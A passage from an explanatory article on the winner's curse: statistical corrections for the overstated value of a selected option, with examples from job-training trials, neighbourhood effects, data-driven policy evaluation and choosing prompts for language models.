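Some statistical methods account for the selection without a prior. They give a range that contains the winner's true value with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, whatever the true values are. An ordinary confidence interval around the winning score doesn't do this. In simulations based on JOBSTART, Andrews and colleagues found that the usual estimate for the winning site was too high nearly 90% of the time, by a median of almost $2,000, and that the usual 95% interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time.

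Their conditional method uses the fact that the winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's. If the errors are normal, the winner's score therefore follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. The method estimates the winner's true value as the one that would make the observed score the median of this truncated distribution. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever option wins. Using other percentiles in place of the median gives the ends of the interval.

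The deduction depends on how far the winner leads the runner-up. The table gives the deduction, calculated directly for independent normal errors, in standard errors of the winner's score.

| Lead over the runner-up | Deduction from the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 |

When the winner leads by a wide margin, the runner-up's score hardly affects the conditional interval. A tiny lead is compatible with a very low true value, because an option whose true value is far below the runner-up's score would rarely win, and when it did, it would usually win by very little. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites a proof that these intervals have infinite average length.

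A cruder method widens the intervals for all the options until there is a 95% chance that every interval contains its option's true value, and then uses the winner's interval. With ten independent options, each interval extends 2.80 standard errors either side of the score instead of 1.96. The winner's interval is valid whichever option wins, but it is unnecessarily wide when one option is clearly ahead.

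Andrews and colleagues combine the two methods in a hybrid. It first calculates a very wide interval of the second kind, which contains the true value 99.5% of the time, and then applies the conditional method assuming the true value lies inside that interval. With ten independent options, the estimate can't fall more than about 3.5 standard errors below the winning score, so a deduction of 6.8 is impossible. However, the guarantee holds on average over all possible winners, not separately for each one.

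In the neighbourhood data, the uncorrected estimates implied that moving to the selected areas would raise a child's adult income by 12.25 percentile points on average. The hybrid estimate was 10.27 points and the conditional estimate 8.19. The average interval was 1.13 points wide without correction, 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the conditional method.

In JOBSTART, correcting for selection made almost no difference. The programme at one site, in San Jose, had raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, and the government tried to reproduce it at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. San Jose was so far ahead of the other 12 original sites that the conditional and hybrid methods changed its estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse alone can't explain the failure and that the programmes probably had different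 effects. They had to reconstruct the standard errors from incomplete published results, but the conclusion held unless the true standard errors were at least 1.7 times as large as the reconstructed ones.

The zoom correction of Zrnic and Fithian also adapts to how close the other options are to the best. For each possible set of true values, it allows every option an error of up to r or half its distance from the best true value, whichever is larger. The method picks the smallest r for which the chance of any option exceeding its allowance is at most 5%. Options far behind the best almost never exceed their allowance, so they add little to this chance. The final interval contains every true value of the winner that is compatible with the observed scores, meaning that no option's error would exceed its allowance.

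With ten equally good options, r is 2.80 standard errors, as with the cruder method. It falls to 1.96 as one option gets far ahead, so a clear winner gets the ordinary interval. The hybrid method's interval never becomes that narrow, because the method uses part of its 5% error allowance on the wide interval. The zoom correction also works when the chooser doesn't know how the errors on different options are related. Allowing for this raises the largest r for ten options only from 2.80 to 2.81.

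All these intervals depend on a correct standard error. An ensemble of five members with a correlation of 0.5 between them has a standard error of 0.77, but estimating it from the spread of their scores gives only 0.32. An interval based on that estimate would be less than half as wide as it should be, even if the correction for selection were perfect.

### How the corrections compare

Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, repeating each set-up 20,000 times. They also tested bootstrap corrections, which repeatedly resample the data, pick a winner in each new sample, and measure how much higher that winner's average is in the new sample than in the original data. These corrections then subtract the average difference from the original winner's estimate.

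When treatments are equally good, the basic bootstrap usually deducts too little because it treats the observed gap between them as real, and so assumes they are less closely matched than they are. With two equally good treatments and normal errors, it removes about 71% of the overstatement on average, by direct calculation. Drawing smaller bootstrap samples increases the deduction, but Berman and colleagues found that this could make the estimate too low, and there is no established rule for choosing the sample size.

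The table gives their recommendations. The effect size is the true difference between treatments, measured in standard deviations of individual outcomes.

| Effect size | Least bias for the winner's value | Least bias for the best value | Most reliable 95% interval | Least regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Sample splitting | No difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Hybrid or empirical likelihood | Uncorrected averages |
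| 0.8 | Uncorrected average | Uncorrected average | Uncorrected interval | Uncorrected averages |

Berman and colleagues adapted empirical likelihood, an established way of calculating confidence intervals, to this problem. Their method first tests whether the treatments are too close to tell apart, then sets the width of the interval accordingly. With yes-or-no outcomes, their method remained reliable in small samples, while the intervals from sample splitting and the hybrid method missed the true value too often.

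No correction did best on every target. The uncorrected averages did well on regret, which is consistent with the result that choosing the highest posterior mean minimises expected regret, because shrinkage doesn't change the order of equally precise averages with the same prior. A chooser can pick the winner using all the data and then estimate its value with another method.

Correcting the bias often makes the estimate noisier, so a firm that wants strong evidence before replacing its existing product may no longer be able to tell whether the winner is better. In simulations based on a commercial testing platform, where many treatments had no effect, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value, but Bayesian shrinkage had the smallest mean squared error, which counts both bias and noise.

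### Policies based on predicted outcomes

These comparisons assume that each treatment's average is unbiased, as it is in a randomised trial. The problem is harder when a policy assigns different treatments to different people and a model has to predict what would have happened under other assignments. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found 55 papers published in *Management Science* in the past decade that reported gains from such policies. All but two used a model's predictions to measure the gains.

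Some of those papers tried to avoid the winner's curse by training one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it. Bastani and colleagues show that this can fail even if the original data come from a randomised trial and the models predict accurately on new data of the same kind. The two models can be biased in the same direction because their functional form is wrong or because training pulls predictions towards an average where data are scarce.

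Suppose people with a certain background struggle to find work in every city, but most of the past cases are from one city. A model may learn that they struggle there but predict average results for them everywhere else. The policy then sends them elsewhere, and a second model trained in the same way also predicts that they will do well. The two models make the same error even though they were trained on separate data, as two groups of ensemble members do when they overrate the same option.

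Bastani and colleagues tested this with a simulation of refugee resettlement in which no assignment policy could raise expected employment above that of random assignment. The usual model-based method still estimated gains of around 60%, which is within the range of 22% to 75% reported in published studies of this problem. The method could therefore have produced the published gains without any real improvement, though the simulation doesn't show that those gains were false.

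When past assignments were random, an evaluator can estimate a new policy's value without a model's predictions. If each person was equally likely to go to any of ten cities, the evaluator can look only at the people who went where the new policy would have sent them, and count each of them ten times. On separate data, this estimate is unbiased, but it can be very noisy because it uses only about a tenth of the cases. After Bastani and colleagues privately shared their criticism, one of the refugee research teams developed model-free estimates to establish its study's gains.

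### Choosing prompts for language models

People who build systems on language models often test many prompts, keep the one with the highest accuracy, and report that accuracy. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), an August preprint that has not been peer reviewed, measured how much this overstates the chosen prompt's true accuracy on three text-classification tasks with two small models. The overstatement grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of test items. With 100 prompts and 100 items, it reached 8.8 percentage points on one task.

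The prompts made many of the same mistakes, and errors shared by all of them don't affect which one is selected. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. That count seems low. Accuracy measured on 100 items has a standard error of at most 5 points, so the 8.8-point overstatement is at least 1.76 standard errors, about what 15 equally good, independent prompts would produce. The upper limit √(2 log K) reaches 1.76 with fewer than five prompts, so the count may depend on which formula converts the overstatement into a number of prompts.

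A correction that treated all the prompts as independent deducted so much that it was worse than no correction. A correction that used the smaller effective number of prompts had a mean squared error at least as low as that of any other method in the comparison, including cross-fitting and the bootstrap. On tasks where accuracy was already near its ceiling, the best use of a fixed testing budget was to put almost all of it into more test items per prompt, but testing more prompts continued to help where there was still room to improve.
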